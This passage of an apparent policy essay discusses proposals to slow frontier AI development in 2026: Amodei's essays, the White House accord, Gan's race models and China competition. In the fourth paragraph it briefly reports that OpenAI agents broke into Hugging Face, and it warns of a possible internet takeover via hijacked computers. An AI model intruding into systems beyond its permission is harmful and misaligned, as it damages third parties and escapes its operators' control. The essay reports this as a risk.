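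| *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* | Three equal companies | Only if companies publish their findings | A common rule slows the race far more than one company's restraint |

Gan's two papers conflict. The common rule that stretches 18 months to 69 would put only 0.06% of computing power into capability research. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a share that small lets the foreign follower overtake the American companies after about 13.6 months. The pace that would suit those companies if they were alone is therefore too slow to keep their lead, even if the follower depends on them for most of its progress.

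### Amodei's essays and the White House accord

The public debate grew quickly after Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) quotes his complaint that neither company was acting responsibly. Four days after he resigned, Anthropic's chief executive published an essay calling for a slowdown.

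In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for a change of mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had behaved in a way that could be catastrophic if a more capable group did the same. Amodei feared that within 6–12 months such a group might be able to take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

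The essay proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. Companies would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and that coordinated pacing would not make the United States lose its lead.

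Amodei also warned that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous and called for measures to restrict China's AI development, according to Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026). The measures matter for pacing because export controls slow the follower's own research and blocking distillation reduces what it learns from the leader. In Gan's model, the follower catches a stopped leader in 12 months. Halving what the follower learns from the leader raises that to 14.9 months, and cutting its own research speed by a quarter raises it to 13.5. If the leader moves more slowly than the follower could alone, blocking distillation can delay overtaking but not prevent it.

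Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support for pacing. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. Musk's support is the most surprising, since xAI got an F for safety in June, but a company gives up almost nothing by expressing support.

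On 29 September Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Two of the less cautious developers signed, but Mistral and the Chinese companies did not. The signatories accepted four layers of safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model each company still gains as much from hurrying and the race doesn't slow. The audits could still make companies more careful. But even if every company had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall only from 75% to 54%. Under a common rule on speed, it would be 4%.

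*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls for legislation that would limit the pace of progress and require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. But Amodei calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Amodei recommends safety talks with China while keeping export controls, and welcomes a hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents.

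The most specific limit in the November essay is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much better model to improve its future models. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day version. Lifland (2026) estimated the effects of these measures in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which wants a much longer slowdown.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
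|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| Anthropic's 14-day version, if it lasts | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These middle estimates are very uncertain. Lifland thought that delaying one of Anthropic's pretraining runs by six weeks, while its other research continued, would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or slightly more. Anthropic's own measures are therefore too small to erase its lead over most followers, even if the followers don't slow down. The 60–90-day rule could let a follower like Moonshot close much of the gap.

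In Gan's model, a waiting period that makes researchers use models from some months earlier raises the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 87% if the follower is racing. The rule slows the leader most when its models are most capable, which lets a follower with weaker safety research catch up at a dangerous level of capability. Limiting capability research to 5% of computing power from the start, and giving 25% to safety, lowers the chance to 41%. These percentages assume that the danger from both countries ends when either one finishes. With a two-year pause by both countries, the chance of catastrophe is 7% under that assumption, but 79% if the danger continues until both have finished.

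### The arguments over China and self-regulation

The objection that pacing would help China has some merit. Even Bauschard (2026), a critic of Amodei, agrees in *The Race to What?* that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But a slowdown wouldn't necessarily give China the lead, and Parrack argues that the United States has room to slow down.

Parrack's main reason is that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. A few months' lead in research matters less, because an American company that let a rival catch up could speed up and regain its lead. If the two countries' AI systems were equally capable, the United States could also run about nine times as many AI workers. A steadier pace might lose little time anyway, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

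Parrack says the argument could fail if China pools its computing power when American companies can't, or if export controls break down. The American lead is also worth little if China can distil the models or steal their weights, so Parrack wants companies to use a slowdown to improve their security. This condition is sensible because a theft would let a follower catch up at once, a possibility that neither the toy model nor Gan's includes.

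Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, so the United States needs a deal with China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing.

A deal may be hard to get. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China won't accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to use threats to encourage a mutual one. A joint pause of the kind Gan studies would freeze the gap, leaving China second for as long as it lasted. Gan's follower accepts the pause because a race would be worse for both sides, but this again requires both governments to believe in the danger.

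Other critics doubt that "race" is the right word. Bauschard asks what China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. Bauschard adds that if AI became powerful enough to outweigh those factors, it is unclear why the United States would still control it. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) accuses Amodei of promoting an AI Cold War. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, carried similar criticism from China's state-run Global Times, though both have an interest in opposing restrictions on China.

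China may not be trying to build the best model. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a strategy in which China follows fast for about ten years while it catches up in chipmaking. China would use smuggled chips and stolen advances to keep the gap to one or two years instead of four or five, and rely on its strength in applying AI. If that is right, Chinese companies might not hurry to overtake a leader that slowed down, and they would have fewer new advances to copy. But the strategy is meant for a country that is behind, so China could change it if a slowdown gave it a chance to lead.

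Critics of the industry worry instead that government intervention might mainly protect the profits of today's leaders, a warning for which Fudenberg and Koh cite Cory Doctorow and Ben Horowitz. Limits on speed could do that by holding back any company that would otherwise overtake the leaders. But if the companies are left to make their own agreement, with no penalties for breaking it, each has to trust its competitors to comply.

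The debate is also hard to settle because pacing has no agreed meaning. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that opponents attack things supporters don't want, while supporters promise benefits that might not appear. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a concrete version in which companies would publish audited figures on how they use their computing power and, from January 2027, limit capability research to 15% of it. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that this would delay runaway progress by a year. Nearly every less cautious developer trails the leaders by less than that, so the leaders would risk losing their position unless the followers slowed down too.
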